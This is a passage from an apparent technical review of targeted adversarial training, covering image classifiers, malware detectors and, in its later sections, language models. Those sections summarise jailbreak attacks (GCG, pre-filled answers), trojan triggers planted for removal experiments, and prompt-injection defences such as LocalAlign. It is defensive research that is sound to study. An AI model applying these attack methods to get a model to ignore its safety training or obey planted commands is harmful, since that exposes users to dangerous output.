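can change the prediction. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice the developer estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up with the most probable class among the costly ones. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the true class has probability 0.70, a mistake that doesn't matter has 0.25, and a costly one has 0.05. The ordinary formula gives a guaranteed radius of 0.30, while the cost-sensitive one gives 0.54 against the costly mistake. The network is the same in both cases, so a developer who cares about only some mistakes can claim more robustness before changing the training.

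They also train the network to enlarge these radii. The table gives the share of relevant CIFAR-10 images with a guarantee at a radius of 0.5. "Reweighted" methods are ordinary methods that give more weight in the loss to examples where mistakes matter more. Each of the first two columns shows the best of several methods.

| Mistakes that matter | Uniform | Reweighted | Xin and colleagues' method |
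|---|---|---|---|
| One class labelled as one other | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| One class labelled as any of several others | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| One class labelled as anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Several classes labelled as anything else | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |

A developer who has a cost matrix can get between two-thirds and nearly all of the gain from reweighting alone, which is a very simple change. On one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the new method was about as robust as Zhang and Evans's (93.5% compared with 92.4%) but much more accurate overall (80.9% compared with 61.2%).

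The most realistic test used HAM10k, a set of photographs of skin lesions, and assigned ten times as high a cost to calling a malignant lesion benign as to the reverse. The new method raised the share of costly images with a guarantee to 34.4%, from 21.1% for the best uniform method. With no attacker involved, it found 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for the uniform method. This is a clear improvement, but the network still missed more than half of them, and most of the harm in this application would come from such ordinary errors, which robustness to attack doesn't fix.

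### The other mistakes have costs too

Pfrommer and colleagues build a detector whose architecture protects only one class. Its score is a convex function of the input's features, and a positive score means "malware". A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at a given file limits how quickly any change can lower the score. If a file has a score of 2 and a slope of 4, and the features change no faster than the input, no change smaller than 0.5 can make the file pass as harmless. The tangent does not limit how quickly the score can rise, so harmless files get no such guarantee.

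The developer can enlarge the guarantees by adding a constant to every score, but the detector then flags more harmless files. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a detector that flags everything is perfectly robust but useless. Even a small shift can cause many false alarms when harmless files are far more common than malicious ones. Suppose a detector scans a million harmless files and 100 malicious ones, and a stricter setting catches 20 more malicious files but raises the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points. This adds 1,000 false alarms, so the stricter setting is better only if missing a malicious file is more than 50 times as harmful as a false alarm.

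Some attackers may even want false alarms. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless Windows programs until detectors flagged them as malware. For gradient-based attacks, they only had to reverse the gradient's sign. These attacks succeeded about as often as the usual ones, which disguise malware as harmless. They can get a legitimate company's software blocked and make users distrust the antivirus product, so a zero in the bottom row of the cost matrix would be a mistake for some detectors.

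### Attacks on the class signal

Training against an attack known in advance can also backfire. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, study what they call directed attacks, which weaken the information that identifies an input's class. For example, an attacker might blur, darken or partly cover a bird in a photograph, while people can still see which kind of bird it is.

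A directed attack differs from a targeted one in that it may only make changes that hide the object's class, and it need not aim at any particular label. A targeted attack may also use patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Clarysse and colleagues prove their main result for a linear classifier with two classes. One feature carries the signal, with value r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are random noise. There are fewer training examples than noise features, so the classifier could fit every training label using the noise alone. The attacker can move the signal feature towards the other class by up to ε, which is too small to change the true class. In this setting, the more strongly the developer attacks the training examples, the higher the classifier's test error, both under attack and on clean inputs.

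The reason is visible in the weights that training produces. The ratio of the weight on the signal to the total weight on the noise is

(r − 2ε) : 2γ

where γ measures how well the noise features happen to separate the training examples. Attacking the training data makes the signal look less useful but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier relies more on accidental patterns that won't recur in new data.

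Their simulations used 1,000 features, 50 training examples, r = 12 and a test attack of strength 4. With noise of standard deviation 1, γ is about 4.4. By their formula, ordinary training gives an error of about 0.3% under attack, while training with ε = 4 gives about 18%. With 500 examples, the noise separates the classes much less well, and both errors fall below 0.1%.

The same thing happened with neural networks pretrained on ImageNet. Clarysse and colleagues trained them to tell water birds from land birds on the Waterbirds dataset, which pastes photographs of birds onto random backgrounds. When they trained and tested with motion blur, adversarial training raised the error under attack with 20 training images and lowered it with 50. Ordinary training on 20 images gave an error below 10% on clean images, so the increase wasn't simply due to bad classifiers. With 20 images, adversarial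 training made the predictions slightly harder to change, but a larger rise in clean error outweighed that gain.

Stopping training early did not solve the problem. With 20 images and an attack that changed the bird's brightness, the error under attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, even when each was stopped at its best point. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with a small black square as the attack, searching more thoroughly during training for the most damaging position increased the final error.

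These results are not evidence against training on the usual pixel-level attacks. When Clarysse and colleagues used small L2 or L∞ perturbations on Waterbirds, adversarial training reduced the error under attack even with very few images. The danger therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make, not on which label the attacker wants. Training on targeted PGD with a small dataset should avoid this problem, though none of these experiments used a fixed target among several classes.

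### When a narrow defence pays

Malware detection comes closest to meeting the first condition, that the attacker's goal stays the same, because the author of a malicious file has only one wrong label to aim for. On CIFAR-10 an attacker can switch targets, so a developer should leave a mistake out of training only if it would be harmless no matter who caused it. A cost matrix should describe the harm to the people who rely on the classifier, which usually changes less than a guess about what an attacker wants.

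The second condition is that the other mistakes do little harm. The developer needs to multiply the harm of each mistake by how often it would occur, as in the false-alarm example, and to consider whether anyone would cause it deliberately. A small positive weight is often safer than zero. In Zhang and Evans's loss, a weight of zero removes the mistake from the robustness term altogether, while a small weight keeps training the network against it, and does so more strongly if the network becomes easy to push into that mistake.

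There must also be enough data, particularly if the expected attack hides the features that identify the class. Software that compresses or encrypts a malicious program may be an attack of this kind, although Clarysse and colleagues tested only images. Nobody has established a general minimum, and the 20 and 50 images in the bird experiments depended on networks already trained on ImageNet. A developer can check by training one network with the attack and one without, then comparing their errors under attack on held-out data.

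## Does robustness to the trained target carry over to other targets and attacks?

Training against one kind of target usually makes a network somewhat harder to push towards other classes as well. There is little evidence on how much harder, partly because a weak test can make a network look robust against every target, including the one used in training. The best-known example is adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence. Its developers reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, but a second group measured 0.6% on a released version.

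### The claim for adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow train on batches of clean and attacked images, and add a penalty when the logits of a clean image differ from those of its attacked version. For m images with logits f(x), the loss is

J + λ · (1/m) Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − f(x′_i)‖²

where J is the usual classification loss on both kinds of image and λ is the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that both pictures show a cat, but not that they show the same cat. Kannan and colleagues expected this extra information to steer the network towards meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

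TRADES also compares the clean and attacked predictions, but it uses probabilities instead of logits, which can matter when the attack has a target. In the three-class example, the attack targeting C changes the logits by (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) and causes no error, while the attack targeting B changes them by (−0.25, 0.25, 0) and causes one. The pairing penalty is three times as large for the harmless attack (0.375 for C and 0.125 for B), but the TRADES divergence is larger for the harmful one (0.015 for C and 0.029 for B). Much of the logit pairing penalty may therefore come from classes that were never close to overtaking the true one, though this example is only one made-up input.

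On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained and tested only with targeted attacks. The test attacks aimed at a random class or the least likely class, took at most ten steps, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. Under the most damaging of these attacks, adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised an Inception v3 network's accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 72%.

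### The re-evaluation

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They ran the evaluation code that came with the network and found that raising PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

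| Test with a budget of 16 levels | Accuracy | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, targeted, at most 10 steps | 27.9% | Not given |
| Random target, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The targeted attack succeeds only when the network assigns the image to the chosen class, so fewer than 1% of the images ended up in some other wrong class. An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget.

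Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images. They moved each image in two directions, one along the sign of the gradient and one that shifted every pixel up or down at random. Around some images, the logit-pairing network had a bumpier loss surface than the undefended network, with a dip close to the original image. Attacks on it needed more steps but still succeeded. This is a form of gradient masking, which had appeared earlier in networks trained on one-step attacks.

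The 0.6% does not directly refute the 27.9%, because Kannan and colleagues told the group that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The released network was also trained to classify only clean images, with the pairing penalty added, according to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018). Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend adding the penalty to adversarial training instead.

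### Was the problem the target or the weak attack?

Engstrom and colleagues criticise the use of targets in both training and testing. Resisting only targeted attacks is a weaker defence than resisting untargeted ones, so the reported accuracy of 27.9% would have been a limited result even if it were correct. But the network they tested did not resist targeted attacks either. With random targets and the same perturbation budget, a longer search reduced its accuracy almost to zero, and removing the target lowered it by only another half a percentage point.

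Mosbach and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the strength of the search, keeping the network, perturbation budget and target rule the same. They tested another model released by Kannan and colleagues, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. With random targets, its accuracy was 31.8% against ten steps, 10.0% against 400 larger steps, and 3.6% with 100 random restarts. The original test had therefore been too weak to measure robustness even to the targeted attack.

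Even with enough steps, a targeted attack can miss errors that an untargeted attack would find. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 did far better against random targets than against untargeted attacks, and running the random-target attack for more steps would not have closed most of that gap.

### What logit pairing adds to adversarial training

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two defences that take little compute and need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach and colleagues trained MNIST networks with each defence and ran untargeted attacks on them, using a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

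| Training on MNIST | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images only | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two low-compute methods lost nearly all their apparent robustness, while adversarial training lost about seven points. For some images, only a small share of the random starting points led to an error. SPSA, a different kind of attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly perturbed inputs, did not expose this weakness and left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy.

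Adversarial logit pairing did better than the methods that need less computation. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, combining the pairing penalty with a classification loss on clean images gave 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the better of two forms of adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the penalty to training on targeted attacks alone raised accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so the 0.2-point gain is a difference of two images.

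### From the least likely class to random classes

The same Tiny ImageNet experiments are the closest available test of whether robustness carries over between targets. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks on either untargeted attacks or attacks towards the least likely class, then tested each network against attacks towards random and least likely classes. The table shows accuracy under attacks with 400 steps and 100 restarts.

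| Attack in training | Attacked share of batch | Pairing penalty | Clean | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Half | No | 54.7% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Least likely | Half | No | 46.3% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Untargeted | Half | Yes | 37.4% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Least likely | Half | Yes | 45.2% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Untargeted | All | No | 19.6% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Least likely | All | No | 41.2% | 16.3% | 21.8% |
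| Least likely | All | Yes | 37.0% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

The four networks trained against attacks targeting the least likely class were 3 to 6 points more accurate against that target than against random ones. They kept between 71% and 84% of their robust accuracy when the target changed. Networks trained on untargeted attacks show no consistent difference between the two tests, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise because the least likely class is harder to reach on any network. A few points of robustness seem specific to the trained target, while the rest carries over. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

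Mosbach and colleagues say these results support Engstrom and colleagues' suggestion that untargeted training gives more robustness. The results do support it when half of each batch is attacked. Without the penalty, the untargeted network was more accurate even against attacks targeting the least likely class, which the other network had been trained on. The results don't support it when the whole batch is attacked, but the untargeted network's clean accuracy was only 19.6% in that case, so its training had probably failed.

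Switching the target from the least likely class to a random one is also a fairly easy test, because with 200 classes a random target is seldom similar to the true class. Mosbach and colleagues did not run untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under those attacks could be much lower, as it was for Xie and colleagues' network.

### Other kinds of perturbation

An attacker can also change the image in ways not included in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of change. Three were pixel changes, measured by the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes). The fourth altered the values that JPEG compression stores, and the fifth bent the image slightly (elastic distortion). Every attack in training and testing aimed at a random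 wrong class.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) is a larger study by some of the same researchers. It kept the random targets, and its 2020 revision added artificial fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The study's score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with that of networks trained against the same attack, and 100 means the network does equally well. The table shows the results of training with elastic distortions of increasing size.

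| Training | Score against L∞ | Score against elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| Elastic, size 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic, size 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic, size 8 | 31 | 91 |

Training on elastic distortions made a network much more robust to L∞ attacks than ordinary training did. But training on larger distortions improved only the score against elastic attacks. The earlier study found the same pattern for all four of its other perturbation types.

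L∞ training had a similar limit. Up to a budget of 4 levels, larger budgets raised both the L∞ score and the average score on six other types of attack. From 8 levels up, the L∞ score kept rising but the average fell, so testing only with the training attack would have missed the decline. The average was 14.0 with no defence and 50.7 with L2 training, the best of the single-attack methods compared. Training on L2 and L∞ together reached 50.9 but took twice the computation.

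In the 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced this benchmark with one based on 19 attacks that do not limit pixel changes by a norm. The main score is now the average accuracy under eight of them. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this score was 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with L∞ training and 13.9% with L2 training. The L∞ and L2 networks had similar clean accuracy, so a weaker attack during training does not fully explain the advantage of L2 training. On CIFAR-10, however, L2 and L∞ training scored about the same (51.2% and 51.5%) when the training data also included a very large set of generated images.

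Some networks without adversarial training did even better. ConvNeXt V2, a large modern network, scored 19.2%, although its accuracy under an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 was 0.0%. A network can therefore resist other attacks to some degree without resisting small pixel changes.

It is unclear whether the 2023 attacks still use targets. The paper counts any wrong prediction as a success and elsewhere defines y as the true label, but its formula minimises the loss on y, which makes sense only if y is a target.

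Results are worse when the attacker can choose among several types of change to the input. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), 16 models were tested on a separate benchmark, MultiRobustBench, against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and their worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test a method that repeatedly adjusts which attack it trains on. The paper reports a better average score on a ResNet-18 and comparable scores on other networks.

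The two 2019 studies used the same target rule in training and testing, so they show how robustness transfers between types of change but don't test whether it transfers between targets. Their scores could also be considerably lower under untargeted attacks.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train a network against one constant target class and then test it against each of the others. Such an experiment would be easy to run on CIFAR-10. A developer would train ten networks, one for each constant target, with the same budget and number of steps, and then test each network with a long attack towards every class, as well as an untargeted attack.

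Let e(t, s) be the error rate when the network trained against class t is attacked towards class s, leaving out images that already belong to s. Let e(0, s) be the error rate of an ordinary network under the same attack. The share of the protection that carries over from t to s is then

(e(0, s) − e(t, s)) / (e(0, s) − e(s, s))

If attacks towards "dog" cause errors on 100% of images for the ordinary network, 40% for the network trained against "dog" and 70% for the one trained against "airplane", the share is one half, because training against "airplane" lowers the error rate by 30 percentage points and training against "dog" lowers it by 60. A negative share would mean that training against "airplane" had made the network more vulnerable to attacks towards "dog".

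Most values will probably be above zero, because the gradient formula implies that each update lowers every wrong class's logit, not just the target's. Transfer should be greater between similar classes, such as cat and dog, than between dissimilar ones, such as cat and airplane. But a network can also resist its trained target by predicting that class less often, which would not help against other targets. The developer should therefore check how often each network predicts its target class on clean images, and report results separately for images of that class.

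The experiment also needs a network trained on untargeted attacks, with a smaller budget chosen to match clean accuracy. Otherwise a low value could arise because the training attack is weak, not because of its direction. With ten-step attacks, the ten constant-target networks would take 110 passes per image in total, not much more than the 91 for a single network trained with BETA. Repeating the runs several times would still be feasible.

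### How to test a network trained on targets

Until someone has measured this transfer, a developer should test with untargeted attacks and with every target, whatever target the training used. In practice, this means the following:

- Attack the trained target first, and keep adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Try several step sizes, because the default settings hid most of the errors in the logit-squeezing network.
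- Run untargeted attacks with the cross-entropy loss and with a margin loss.
- Attack every wrong class in turn. With hundreds of classes, use the most probable wrong ones for each image, as AutoAttack does, and add the trained target if it is not among them.
- Count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of these attacks.

The developer should also try examples computed on other robust networks. Kannan and colleagues used a logit-pairing network to compute examples aimed at random classes. These examples lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network under transferred attacks from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues suggest that their examples worked better because the logit-pairing network had trained on multi-step attacks.

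On ImageNet, some of the errors this procedure finds will be confusions between similar breeds of dog, which is why researchers recommended targeted tests there. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the recommendation was about evaluating attacks and does not extend to showing that a defence is secure. A developer who considers such confusions harmless can list them before testing and leave them out of the count. The test should still include every remaining target, because an attacker can choose the easiest one.

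## Do text classifiers and language models show the same pattern?

In the one direct comparison on generative language models, training on attacks aimed at a harmful answer gave more robustness than training on untargeted attacks, which is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. For text classifiers, the best-known targeted method slightly raises ordinary accuracy, but its developers did not test it under attack.

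### Why text attacks change embeddings

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. A network first splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the splitting is not differentiable, so gradients cannot reach the text itself. They can reach the embeddings, so adversarial training for text usually perturbs those, much as PGD perturbs pixels. But a perturbed embedding seldom matches a real token, so the attacked input usually could not be typed. A model that resists these perturbations may therefore still be vulnerable to changes in wording.

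### Targets drawn from the model's own mistakes

Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, as a classifier. One of their tasks, MNLI, asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). BERT mistook other pairs for neutral ones more often than the reverse. Their method, TAT, keeps a running tally e(y, t) of how often the network predicts class t when the true class is y, and draws the target with probability

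P(t) = e(y, t) / Σ_{j≠y} e(y, j)

If the network labels 8% of contradictions as neutral and 2% as implications, an attack on a contradiction targets "neutral" 80% of the time. These error rates depend on both the true class and the target, whereas the false-positive score in FAIR-TAT depends only on the target. Pereira and colleagues update the rates after each pass through the data, but a fixed table of errors from an ordinarily trained network worked about as well, so a developer could set the attack probabilities before training starts.

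The rest of the method resembles targeted TRADES. The attack takes one step and may change each entry of an embedding by at most 0.00001. The untargeted counterpart, virtual adversarial training (VAT), looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. Both methods take about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

The table compares them with ordinary training and with FreeLB, another untargeted method. GLUE is a collection of language tasks. The other columns show accuracy on different sets of sentence pairs after training only on MNLI.

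| Training | GLUE average | HANS | SNLI | SciTail | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5 | 55.4% | 80.1% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| FreeLB | 83.5 | 62.0% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 56.8% |
| VAT | 83.7 | 62.5% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| TAT | 84.2 | 65.8% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 60.6% |

The choice of target cannot explain most of TAT's half-point gain over VAT on GLUE. Six of the eight tasks have only two labels, which leaves one wrong label to target, yet TAT scored 0.2 to 1.4 points higher than VAT on those tasks. The 1.4-point gain was on RTE, whose development set has only 277 examples, so it amounts to about four examples. A likelier reason for the overall gain is that VAT may push a prediction in either direction, while TAT always pushes it towards the wrong label.

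The gains of 3.3 points on HANS and 2.5 on MedNLI are more interesting, because MNLI has three labels, so the tally could matter. But Pereira and colleagues did not compare targets chosen using the tally with uniformly random ones, which might have worked as well.

They also trained a larger network, XLM-R, on English sentence pairs and tested it on XNLI in 15 languages. TAT averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training and 81.4% for the best earlier methods. Those methods did not include VAT, so there is no XNLI comparison of targeted and untargeted training in the same algorithm.

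These figures all measure ordinary accuracy. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to be hard for networks trained on MNLI, and MedNLI contains medical text, so the results suggest that TAT helps with unfamiliar inputs. They do not show how well TAT would work against an attacker who adapts to the network.

Casper and colleagues tested a text classifier on adversarial examples written by people. The classifier had to recognise descriptions of someone being injured. Perturbing a hidden layer during training gave a slightly better balance between ordinary performance and robustness than perturbing the embeddings. But because the task had only two labels, the experiment can't show whether it is better to train against targeted or untargeted attacks.

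### From wrong classes to unwanted answers

Unlike classifiers, generative language models write an answer one token at a time, and the answer as a whole has no correct label. The target of an attack is not a class but an output the developer doesn't want, such as instructions for something dangerous. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), training should make a classifier keep the same label when its input changes slightly, whereas it should make a language model avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

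Researchers also measure robustness differently for language models. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This resembles a cost matrix that penalizes only one kind of mistake.

### Untargeted and targeted latent attacks

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's internal activations instead of its input. Write f for the layers before the perturbation and g for the layers after it. In the untargeted version that Casper and colleagues used, the attack solves

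max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the desired output, and training lowers the same loss. They don't expect real attackers to reach the activations. Their hope is that a failure which is hard to trigger with text is easier to trigger from inside the network, so that training can remove it before anyone finds the text.

Their results on text generation were mixed. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to produce undesirable text and to respond to several trojans, which are trigger words that each prompt a set response, and then tried to remove both behaviors by training on desirable text alone. On one dataset, latent attacks removed undesirable text better than embedding attacks but removed trojans less well. On the other, they removed trojans better and made no difference to undesirable text. Some settings made a trojan stronger. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, which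 are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and left targeted attacks to future work.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took up that suggestion. Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The attack and the defence minimise opposite losses:

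- Attack: −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))
- Defence: −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ))

The attack makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the defence does the reverse. An additional loss term on ordinary conversations, without any attack, helps preserve the model's general ability. The attack perturbs the embeddings and four layers spread through the network, but only at prompt positions.

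The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the defence loss without perturbations, and compute counts forward and backward passes.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Answers harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attack success: direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
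| Attack success: requests reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success: attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success: optimised text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Relative compute | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Training against targeted attacks therefore gave considerably more robustness than refusal training alone, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases more than half of the successes counted by their automatic grader were false positives. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

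On Llama-2-7B, the latent method did at least as well on all but one measure as R2D2, which trains on attacks that search for actual text. The latent method needed nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many.

### Does an untargeted attack waste its effort?

In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues removed the harmful answer from the attack's goal, so that it only made the refusal less likely. With the same amount of compute, training against this untargeted attack gave much less robustness than training against the targeted one to GCG and to attacks that supply the start of the answer. In most other cases, robustness was similar or slightly lower. The untargeted version also did less damage to the model's general ability.

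The roles of the two attacks were reversed on CIFAR-10, but the trade-off was similar. In both cases, one attack was better suited to causing the failures that count, and training against it gave more robustness but lower ordinary performance than training against the other.

The number of harmless failures probably explains the reversal. Every wrong class counts as an error for an image classifier. A language model can depart from its expected refusal in many ways, but most are harmless, such as refusing in other words or writing nonsense. Any of these departures counts as success for an untargeted attack.

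Suppose, as a simplification, that each possible answer is a class, and that an attack lowers the probability of the expected refusal from 0.90 to 0.10. An untargeted attack might spread the remaining 0.90 over other refusals (0.50), nonsense (0.39) and the harmful answer (0.01). A targeted attack might instead raise the harmful answer to 0.60. Each of the two terms in the defence loss pushes the harmful answer's logit down with a strength equal to that answer's probability, so the push is 60 times as strong after the targeted attack.

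The results only partly support this explanation. GCG searches for text that makes a chosen reply likely, and supplying the start of an answer also steers the model towards a particular reply. Training that never raises the probability of a harmful answer should prepare a model poorly for both attacks. Direct requests provide little evidence for or against the explanation, because refusal training had already reduced their success rate to zero.

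Reworded requests fit this pattern less well. Targeted training lowered their success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%, and untargeted training did at most slightly worse, so untargeted perturbations must also have helped. This may be because complying is one of the likelier alternatives to refusing for a model trained to be helpful, so perturbations that make refusal less likely also make compliance more likely.

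As on CIFAR-10, a difference in strength could also explain part of the gap. The untargeted version preserved more general ability, so it might have gained robustness from a larger perturbation budget. To test directly whether harmless failures explain the gap, researchers could read what the model writes under each kind of perturbation and count the refusals, nonsense and harmful answers.

### Fixed and varied target outputs

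The target used in training need not match the attacker's exactly. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove hidden triggers from five models without knowing what the triggers were, using separate harmful text as the targets. With its trigger present, one model scored −12.9 on a measure of safety. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, raised this to −8.7, and adding targeted latent attacks raised it to 2.7. Adding the attacks helped on all five models.

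A small set of fixed targets can still be too narrow. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in a document or web page that the model reads. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains on hand-written commands whose answers are often nothing like the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is "True", the planted command might ask for a multiplication whose answer is "98".

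Random targets can cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes during training. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers, so a hand-written set covers almost none. LocalAlign therefore uses a language model to write a new command for each example, with an answer that is wrong but close to the correct one, such as "False". It also gives more weight to examples where the model is only slightly more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one. This is similar to targeting the most confusing class.

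The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for four test sets unlike the training data. On two other test sets, the rates were below 1% for every version shown.

| Training | HotpotQA | Qasper | InjecAgent | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 44.0% | 45.0% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| LocalAlign with fixed targets | 24.0% | 27.0% | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| LocalAlign with new targets, not restricted to similar tasks | 27.0% | 28.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
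| Full LocalAlign | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Replacing the fixed targets lowered the attack success rate on all four test sets. On InjecAgent and MMLU, varying the targets seems to have been enough, since it worked even when the new targets could come from unrelated tasks. On HotpotQA and Qasper, varied targets helped only when they stayed close to the original task. The evidence for this distinction is weaker, because removing any of the other rules for writing commands also raised the rates on those two sets. The rates there are all whole percentages, which suggests that each set had only about 100 test cases.

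Gong and colleagues vary the target because searching for the most damaging command would take too much computation. They estimate that training with such a search would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning. Varying the target may also help against commands found by search. When an attacker who knew about the defence used GCG, the success rate was 2.40% against Meta-SecAlign and 0.48% against LocalAlign. These percentages fit a test of 208 examples, so the attack probably succeeded five times against Meta-SecAlign and once against LocalAlign.

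The defence lowered Llama-3.1's score on a test of following instructions from 80.3% to 75.2% with Meta-SecAlign and to 73.9% with LocalAlign, so most of the drop occurred even without varying the targets.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the beginning of an answer. Earlier work trained models to recover from a fixed set of harmful openings. The new method uses openings that the current model produces under attack, so the training examples change as the model changes.
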